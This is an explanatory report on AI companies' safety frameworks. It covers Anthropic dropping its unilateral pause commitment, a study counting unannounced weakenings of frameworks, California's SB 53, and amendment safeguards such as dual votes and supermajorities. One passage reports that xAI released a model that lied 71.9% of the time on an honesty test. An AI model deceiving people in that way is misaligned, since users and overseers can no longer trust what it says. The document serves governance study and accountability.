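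Anthropic has also tightened some rules since version 3.0. In April 2026 it let the Trust request an outside review of its risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in the public versions of the reports. But it also stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. At least 200 employees must still see them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

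### The case for version 3.0

In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) argues that the old policy partly worked. It pushed the company to build better classifiers against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without such a policy, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities.

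But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends.

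Meanwhile, the American government had not taken up AI safety in the way Anthropic hoped, and the later safeguards looked very hard for the company to build alone. A report from the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and says it will likely require help from the government's national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

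Karnofsky describes how requirements that nobody expects to meet can distort a company's work. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the model weights from foreign governments by then, short of a pause that might last years. Staff could either work on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. They also had an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing it would trigger a requirement the company couldn't meet. Hard but achievable requirements, like the ASL-3 protections, had focused people's efforts much better.

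He also argues that a lone pause may not make the world safer, which is the most important claim in the dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's models add 3. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 4 points to 3. But the company might also lose its influence over regulation, its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and revenue that would go to the rival instead. If that raised the rival's contribution to 4.5 points, the pause would have increased the total risk.

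A pause by one company helps only if it removes more risk than it adds at other companies. Anthropic thinks such a pause could easily add more than it removes, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky accepts that pausing might sometimes be the best way to warn people, but he expects that, without convincing evidence of danger, most people would think the company was raising a false alarm. He doesn't want Anthropic to be bound in advance to pause in circumstances it doesn't yet know.

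Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while less careful companies continued. It changed the policy before reaching the higher thresholds. That is better than changing it just before a release, but it also means that nobody has tested the claim that a lone pause would fail.

### The case against it

Critics of version 3.0 object that a company has not really committed to a pause if it can cancel the commitment when a pause becomes likely. Some say Anthropic employees had assured them that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to abandon it. These critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to give up the promise to pause.

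Karnofsky replies that he always expected big changes to a first attempt and that a unilateral pause was never one of his main goals. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people a different impression. The old text supports both sides, since the promise to pause training was in the body of the policy and the exception for careless rivals was in a footnote.

A binding promise is most useful when the company would later prefer to break it, as Kydland and Prescott's work on time inconsistency suggests. If Anthropic drops a duty whenever it seems too burdensome, the remaining duties will mostly require things the company would have done anyway. Karnofsky answers that people should judge each change on its merits, because a rigid promise based on a bad forecast can force a company to waste effort or even increase risk. That is a good reason to allow amendments, but it doesn't explain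 why the company that benefits from an amendment should be the one to judge it.

Other critics think Anthropic treats weak political support for regulation as something it can't change. They argue that, as one of the world's leading AI developers, it can influence what governments consider possible, and that a pause in development that seriously hurt the company might be more persuasive than another report. Anthropic's published plans do propose regulation that would grow stricter as risks increase. It is hard to know whether a pause would persuade anyone, since no leading company has tried one on these terms.

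In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. He still credits the company for doing this openly, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the commitments later or changing the policy just before a release.

The Future of Life Institute is harsher in its July 2026 index. Seven experts in AI and its governance graded each company from A to F in six areas, based on 37 indicators compiled from public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts described the leading companies' retreat from unilateral pauses as a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". No company got better than a C- for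 its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which requires the company to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks but leaves that judgement to the company.

The index records expert opinion about companies' overall conduct, not how much risk a particular amendment added. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, even though the institute urged it to reverse the change to its pause commitments.

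Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks in more detail, scoring each against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate version 3.0 and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

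The results weaken the argument that stricter duties are out of reach, at least for governance. A company that combined the best governance practices of all twelve would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. Most of the companies did not describe a senior executive in charge of risk. One company may be unable to protect a model from a foreign intelligence service today, but it can appoint an auditor, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

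## Measuring changes that companies do not announce

Anthropic announced its decision to drop its pause commitment, so outsiders could argue about it. Companies also make changes to their frameworks that they leave out of their announcements. A material change to a commitment is a silent revision if the developer doesn't identify it in its published account. To find one, a reader has to compare the old and new texts line by line.

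*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each framework at a single moment, so it couldn't show how often companies make unannounced changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions and measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the company's own account.

### How the study counts changes

Zhu collected 43 framework versions from the twelve developers that have published a framework, along with each developer's account of what it changed. Five of the developers have only one labelled version. The other seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) have made nineteen revisions. The main analysis covers twelve of these, comparing the versions immediately before and after each revision.

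Zhu traced 710 commitments across the twelve pairs of versions and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added each one. A commitment is any statement that binds a company to a practice, however weakly, so "we will", "we aim to" and "we may" all count, as do plain descriptions of what the company does. A relocated commitment now appears only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another.

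Only material changes enter the results. Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, that it will publish the results, and that it will hold back any model that exceeds a certain score. The company could make a material change on any of six dimensions:

- Scope: it tests only its largest models.
- Threshold or trigger: it raises the score.
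- Actor: its own staff run the tests.
- Strength of the obligation: "will" becomes "may".
- Disclosure: it publishes only a summary.
- Consequence: it adds a filter instead of holding the model back.

Rewording a promise at the same strength doesn't count.

Zhu then classified each change by what someone who read only the company's account would learn. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group of commitments it belongs to, but not what happened to it. If the account names neither, the change is silent.

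### The silent revision rate

Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number that the company partially announced, and S the number that it left silent. Zhu defines two rates:

strict rate = (S + P)/M

lenient rate = S/M

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partially announced ones and is (27 + 31)/86, or 67%. The lenient rate excludes them and is 27/86, or 31%.

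The end of the pause commitment is one of the 28 announced changes. Anthropic had also promised a comprehensive assessment whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold. It announced a new schedule for risk reports but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger, so Zhu coded that change as partially announced. Anthropic did not announce that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

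Press coverage suggests what an ordinary reader would have learned. CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported the end of the pause promise and the new public goals, both of which Anthropic had explained in its post. A journalist would have had to compare the two policies to notice the missing list.

### What the study found

| Revision | Form of account | Words in account | Listed items | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
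|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
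| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, 252 of 392 material changes (64%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) were silent on the strict reading, and 118 (30%, 26% to 35%) were silent on the lenient reading. The 134 changes that companies partially announced count as silent only on the strict reading. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them.

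The rates depend on how finely one divides a document. If a company cuts three related promises without announcing any of the cuts, that counts as three silent changes. Zhu also grouped the changes by section of the framework and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Companies mostly loosened the commitments they already had. Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75% (70% to 80%), weakened, removed or relocated one. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 revision. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share to 48%, but that would be too generous, since additions include sentences about what a company "may" do.

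Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes left out altogether, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a gap that could easily be chance. On the strict reading, which also counts partial announcements, the figures were 70% and 52%. Companies partially announced 37% of weakenings but only 22% of strengthenings, so the main difference is that they more often raised the subject of a weakened commitment without explaining how they had changed it.

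### What redlines, lists and announcements reveal

A redline is a marked-up copy of a document that shows every insertion and deletion. Of the seven companies, only Anthropic publishes redlines. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

Zhu assumes that a redlined revision has a silent rate of zero, and tests this on Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. Someone who read only Anthropic's changelog and the short entry in its version history would have missed two of them on the strict reading.

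The redline marked fifteen passages but did not distinguish the six purely editorial changes from the rest, so readers had to do that themselves. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic never stated whether the commitment had become stricter or looser. If Zhu had held the redline to the same standard as the other accounts, those two changes might have counted as partially announced.

Itemised accounts list individual changes, while narrative accounts describe the revision in prose, usually in a blog post. The strict rate was 61% (55% to 67%) for itemised accounts and 70% (62% to 77%) for narrative ones. With only eight revisions, this gap may be due to chance. Shuffling the labels among the eight produces a gap at least this large in the same direction 13% of the time.

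Long accounts were not much more informative than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, yet two-thirds of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Zhu thinks the number of listed items matters more than length, because revisions with more items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58). This evidence is weak, because a correlation of that size among eight revisions could be chance, and it shrinks to −0.13 once Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

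A list also helps only if its items are specific. One item in Microsoft's changelog reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in the new version it promised to do so at least every twelve months.

Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling. But in March 2025 Meta removed the words "match or" from the description of which models its framework covers, so it no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available. Both texts were labeled version 1.1, so people with different copies could disagree about which models that version covered.

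### How reliable the figures are

*Silent Revision* is a preprint by a single author, who designed the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the results and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and their developer, Anthropic, accounts for more of the 392 changes than any other company. The results show no obvious favouritism, since 93% of the changes that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made to existing commitments were coded as weakenings. But models from one company may share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

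The models agreed well on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, their agreement with Zhu about announcements was 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions.

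Most of these disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partially, a distinction that the strict rate depends on. Even so, the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to the 58% from Zhu's codes. The lenient rate has been much less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases and recoded many of the silent changes as partially announced.

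The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if each change were independent. The same few people may have written the account of a whole revision, and Anthropic's two revisions and Meta's supply 63% of the changes. The comparison of weakenings with strengthenings has the same problem. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if either result were equally likely in each revision.

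Zhu also had no comparison group. Nobody has applied the same method to hospital protocols or aviation manuals, for example, so 64% may be unusually high or normal.

The study also can't show why companies left changes out. Decoupling would lead them to be vague about weakenings, because an organisation that wants outsiders' approval has reason to advertise its new measures and say little about what it has loosened. But staff who write a changelog may just be proud of the new measures and mention them first. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and has released the documents, codes and scripts so that companies and critics can challenge individual decisions.

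### What the law requires after a revision

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The law's list of definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't include "material modification". The section on frameworks doesn't require companies to mark what they changed or to keep the old version online.

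The EU's Code of Practice requires somewhat more. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach to each update a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. But a few general sentences could meet the changelog requirement, since the Code doesn't require signatories to identify each change.

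A company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. In March 2026 it revised that document's risk levels in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This explanation probably counts as a justification, but readers can't tell from it whether any level became easier or harder to reach. Zhu couldn't find out by comparing the texts either, because Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier versions from its website.

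The second document may also limit which promises the law covers. Model Republic describes the compliance framework as legally binding but vague, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If that is right, Anthropic could rewrite the policy that contains its best-known promises without having to justify the change under SB 53.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that denied having weakened a commitment might break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that doesn't mention the change.

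The strict rate of unannounced changes did not fall after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. There are too few revisions to tell what effect the law had, and requiring companies to justify changes gives them little reason to list them.

### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty that would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and state its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under this duty, Microsoft would have had to write that it had cut the minimum frequency of its framework discussions from every six months to every twelve. It could still have added that the new schedule matched its legal obligations.

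A complete list of changes would especially help auditors, who usually check a company's conduct against the current version of its framework. Any weakening that nobody noticed therefore becomes part of the standard. With the list, auditors could also check the company against its earlier promises and ask why it had dropped some of them.

Zhu thinks a redline would automatically satisfy the duty. That seems too generous, because the proposal calls for the direction of each change, which Anthropic's redline didn't always make clear. A redline of a complete rewrite may also mark nearly every line. But a list alone would let the company decide which changes were material, and the company might leave out an embarrassing one by calling it editorial. Requiring both would deal with most of these problems, because readers could check the list against the redline. They would also need the company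 to keep its old versions public.

A duty to list changes would take companies little work, since word processors can produce a redline in seconds and the people who rewrote a commitment presumably know what they changed. But the duty would only make weakening visible, because a company could comply in full by accurately listing fifty weakened commitments.

### The Midas Project

For now, outsiders mostly depend on volunteers and nonprofits to notice changes. The best-known monitor is the Midas Project. Its online Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones, and cases where the group thinks a company has broken its own rules. The Watchtower can alert people to an individual change, whereas Zhu's study estimates how common such changes are.

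One of its cases shows why it helps to track a company's conduct and the text of its policies together. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Model Republic, the company released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published account of that revision.

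The group also watches for breaches of SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with the law, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times by releasing models without publishing any tiers. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

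OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't cover the risk of losing control of a model, which is one of the four categories in the new framework.

The Midas Project describes its method as public advocacy, and its first major campaign pressed Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents, to publish a safety policy. A campaigning group may look hardest for cases that support its cause, so the number of entries in its log is not a reliable measure of how often companies break their promises. Individual entries are more useful, because readers can check many of them against the companies' own documents.

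## Dual votes and supermajorities for changing a rule

A company that publishes every change to its rules can still weaken them. An amendment rule, which specifies who must approve a change and how, can limit this. One kind is a dual vote, which requires approval from two separately chosen bodies. Delaware companies already change their charters this way, with the board adopting an amendment and the stockholders then voting on it. Safety frameworks are usually ordinary company policies with no such protection.

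### How much a second body adds

Suppose, as before, a company's board has a 10% chance of weakening a rule at each yearly review. The rule then has about a 43% chance of lasting eight reviews intact. Now suppose an outside council must also agree, and it accepts 30% of the changes the board passes to weaken the rule. The risk at each review falls to 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, and the chance of lasting eight reviews intact rises to 0.97^8, or about 78%.

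This assumes that the council decides independently of the board. If it follows the board half the time and otherwise accepts 30% of weakenings as before, it approves 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65% of them. The yearly risk is then 6.5%, and the rule's chance of lasting eight years falls to 0.935^8, about 58%.

More generally, let p be the chance that the board passes a weakening, q the chance that the council agrees when it thinks for itself, and f the share of the time that it just follows the board. The chance that the rule is intact after n reviews is

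[1 − p(f + (1 − f)q)]^n.

A council that always follows the board (f = 1) adds no protection. Even a strict council adds little if it often follows the board. If it follows the board half the time (f = 0.5) and rejects every weakening it judges for itself, the rule still has only a 66% chance of lasting eight reviews.

How the council's members are chosen therefore matters at least as much as how strict they are. If the chief executive nominates the members of both bodies, or the same staff brief both, f will probably be high. A council chosen by a university and a regulator would be more independent, though it might still rely on the company to interpret test results.

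Anthropic already has both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust vote on decisions that it justifies partly by the risk from rivals' models. But the Trust elects most of the board, so the two bodies may disagree less often than they would if they were chosen separately.

### Supermajorities and the cost of a rigid rule

A supermajority requirement makes it harder for a single body to change a rule. In the table's invented example, a five-member board votes once a year, and its members decide independently. Each member has a 30% chance of supporting a harmful weakening of the rule and an 80% chance of supporting a needed correction.

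| Votes needed | Chance a harmful weakening passes | Chance a needed correction passes | Average number of votes until the correction passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 94% | 1.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 74% | 1.4 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 33% | 3.1 |

Requiring four votes instead of three stops about four-fifths of the harmful changes but also about a fifth of the useful ones, which looks like a good tradeoff. Requiring unanimity has a much larger downside. If the rule relied on a test that missed a dangerous ability, the company would keep using that test for about three years on average before all the voters agreed to replace it.

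A company may also be tempted to get around a rule that is hard to amend. Staff may interpret it loosely, or the company may write vague rules from the start so that it never needs permission to change them. Holden Karnofsky's objection to Anthropic's old pause commitment applies to any rule that is difficult to correct.

### Delays, repeat votes and uneven thresholds

A waiting period stops a company from loosening a rule for a model it is about to release. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If amendments had taken 90 days to come into force, the old wording would have applied until 12 August 2025. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, hold the model back or openly break its policy. Critics would also have had three months to object.

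Some constitutions require a second vote after an interval. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A second vote can block changes whose support comes from temporary pressure, such as a rival's launch. It is much less effective if the same people face the same pressure both times, which is why Sweden requires an election between the votes.

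Thresholds can also depend on the direction of the change. California's legislature needs two-thirds of each house to raise taxes, but a simple majority can cut them. A safety framework could require four of five directors to loosen a rule but only three to tighten it, so that the company could respond quickly to a new danger.

Someone would then have to decide whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, for example, was stricter in one way and looser in another. Uneven voting thresholds would give a company an incentive to present such a change as a tightening, or to attach a loosening to something popular. Voting on each part separately would help, as would treating mixed changes as loosenings, which is how Zhu coded them in *Silent Revision*.

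Uneven thresholds also let mistaken restrictions accumulate, because adding a rule takes fewer votes than removing one. Three directors could vote a badly designed test into the framework, and it would stay there even if three later wanted to remove it. Directors who foresaw this might refuse to try out a new test. One remedy is to let a simple majority add a rule for a year and require the higher threshold to make it permanent.

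### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use machine learning, and manufacturers often want to retrain these devices after they go on sale. The FDA's predetermined change control plans allow some changes without reopening the whole question of whether a device is safe. Rost describes the plans as a novel mechanism for devices that evolve.

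In such a plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its X-ray software on images from new brands of scanner, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test images did not fall. The company would normally need a new authorisation to make the software look for a different disease.

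An AI company could likewise list the tests it might replace and the evidence it would need to do so, while leaving the danger thresholds alone. One lapse Anthropic admitted in 2024 was replacing its tests of model autonomy without first amending its policy. A plan made in advance could have allowed the replacement once an outside reviewer confirmed that the new tests detected danger at least as well.

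This only works for changes that somebody foresaw. It also depends on who approves the plan, because a company that approved its own could write itself broad permissions. The FDA's experience also hasn't covered anything like a frontier AI model. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, according to Rost, but none used generative AI. Most were narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers could assess.

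### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, makes some changes easier than others. Countries can use an adjustment to speed up the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, including any that opposed it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

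Article 2 of the treaty requires members to seek consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries that get extra time under the treaty and a majority of the other countries. If 150 countries vote and 100 of them belong to the developing group, those 100 can reach two-thirds on their own, but they still need at least 26 of the other 50.

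The original rule required the support of two-thirds of the members, together accounting for at least half of all members' consumption of the chemicals, so the largest industrial economies could block an adjustment. An amendment agreed in 1990 instead required a majority in each group of countries.

The process has been quick for a treaty. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They made these decisions by consensus, so the double majority served as a fallback.

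The protocol is therefore good evidence that a demanding amendment rule need not prevent countries from tightening limits quickly, but weaker evidence that it can stop a determined attempt to loosen them, since cheap substitutes for CFCs soon made the strict timetable easier to accept. Still, the two groups wanted different things. Many developing countries wanted time and money, while the industrial countries had already used most of the chemicals. An international agreement on AI could similarly divide countries that have leading AI developers from those that don't.

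### Updating the rules on AI chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how countries might govern AI through the chips it runs on. It discusses a proposed security processor, attached to each AI chip, that could verify how the owner uses the chip or enforce agreed rules. The rules would need updating as AI changed, so the countries would have to agree on who could update them.

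Aarne and Petrie favour consensus among named approvers to protect against abuse and treat a supermajority as an alternative. If the United States, China and the European Union all had to approve each update, none would have to fear that the others would switch off its chips. But any one could block an urgent fix. If eight of ten countries had to agree, no single country could block a fix, but eight could impose a rule on the other two. A country powerful enough to stay out of the agreement would probably refuse to join on those terms.

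They also discuss giving updates a limited lifetime, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. A country that likes a permanent rule can keep it by blocking every amendment, but blocking the renewal of a temporary rule brings back the baseline. That encourages the approvers to negotiate, unless one of them prefers the baseline, so the baseline's contents may matter as much as the voting threshold.

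Countries that distrust each other could also build a dual vote into the hardware. Two rival blocs would each make a security processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock if the two gave different outputs. No one could then cheat by exploiting a hidden flaw in only one processor, and countries outside both blocs could trust the chip as long as the blocs did not collude. In the earlier formula, f would be close to zero, because neither bloc would want to follow the other. Aarne and Petrie point out that everyone would still have to trust the casing that protects the mechanism comparing the outputs. Redundancy would also add to the cost, but they think the idea would still be viable if the security overhead were, for example, 10% of a chip's cost instead of 5%.

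### The Trust's powers and Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its main power from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit points out, so trustees who wanted to remove him would have to persuade or replace directors.

The trustees also have some lesser powers. According to Morley and colleagues, they receive advance notice of certain major board decisions and can ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee, but don't need their consent.

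Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
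| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The seven co-founders control the Class F share through Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express. Any four of the seven can therefore decide how to use the share's votes. The share's percentage of the total vote stays the same however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues.

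### How the Trust could be changed before the listing

The Trust's 2023 design allowed three ways to make a major change to its powers, Morley and colleagues explain:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees.

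The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense, because once the Trust could choose most of the directors, such an agreement would have come close to letting the trustees rewrite their own powers.

Morley and colleagues call the stockholder supermajority a "failsafe" against the trustees. It addresses the problem of rigidity, since investors could fix or end a Trust that was doing harm. But it also lets investors, who might lose money because of the Trust, decide when it is doing harm. Anthropic planned for the required supermajority to rise as the company gained experience with the Trust and its technology grew more powerful.

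The figures were in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. Longterm Wiki (2026), a database that uses an AI model to check its entries against documents, gives the later threshold as 85% of voting power. According to another entry, it was 75% until November 2025. In both periods, an alternative route depended partly on the founders' stock.

Non-voting shares did not count towards these totals, so shareholders could meet the 85% threshold with less than 85% of a company's stock. If 30% of the stock has no vote, 85% of the voting stock is only 59.5% of all the stock.

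In 2024, the certificate also required 75% of the board to approve any amendment that affected the Trust. A board of seven would have needed six votes, so any two directors could have blocked an amendment. The directors elected by the Trust might therefore have protected it even where the trustees had no veto.

According to the same wiki entry, the Trust's phase-in period ended in November 2024. The Trust was therefore entitled to elect a majority of directors well over a year before Anthropic announced that Trust-elected directors held a majority. This gives some support to the view that the Trust was slow to use its power.

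### Who could undo the Trust now

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). In June, when the company filed confidentially for the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. The cover pages of the October prospectus describe the new share classes but not the procedure for amending the Trust's powers, so they don't show whether a supermajority can still end the Trust.

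The Class F share makes the question less important. If the 85% threshold survived and Class F votes count towards it, outside investors could no longer end the Trust without the founders, because all other shares combined have 49.9% of the votes. The founders couldn't end it alone either. They would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they own. Outside investors would keep their old power only if the rule excluded the Class F share, as the earlier threshold excluded Class T.

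In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the full prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which he says the company allocates almost entirely based on how much stock each employee has pledged to charity.

This is formally a dual vote, but the founders run the company and can hire, promote and dismiss the employees, so the two groups are far from independent. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive against the board in November 2023, and Anthropic's staff might do the same in a dispute between the founders and the Trust. Linking votes to charitable pledges may reduce the financial pressure, since an employee won't get rich from shares she has promised to give away. But she may still want her charity to sell them for as much as possible.

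The arrangement has a reasonable defence. The founders set up the Trust voluntarily, and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override, nobody could correct the Trust if it strayed from its purpose. Mowshowitz already doubts the Trust's expertise, calling it a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

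Even so, the Trust would matter most when the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust could win that dispute only if enough employees refused to support the founders.

When enough founders have left, the Class F and Class E shares will lapse, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. But Class A holders will also gain control of the general votes, so if a supermajority of stockholders can still end the Trust, Class A holders would have that power.

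## Pressure on the people who apply the rules

Someone has to decide whether test results are bad enough to stop a launch. If that person depends on the company for her pay, her information or her next job, she may apply the same rule more leniently each year without anyone amending it. This can happen even when a dual vote protects the wording of the safety commitment and secure terms protect the people who vote.

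Suppose a framework bars any release that poses a "significant" risk, and a safety officer decides what counts as significant. She compares the harm a bad release would do (H) with the cost of a delay (C), and stops the release when

p × H > C,

where p is her estimate of the chance of harm. Her cut-off is therefore C/H. If the harm would be $1 billion and a delay would cost $10 million, she stops any model with more than a 1% chance of causing it. If a rival's launch raises the cost of delay to $50 million, she tolerates up to 5%. The text of the framework is the same in both cases.

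Most kinds of pressure raise C. An employee with $2 million in unsold shares loses $100,000 if a delay cuts the company's value by 5%, and she may also worry about her next promotion. A fixed launch date makes every extra week of testing look like a failure. Large customers can leave, and politicians can replace the head of a public agency. Control over information and the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan described lower p instead.

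### Boeing's employees and the FAA

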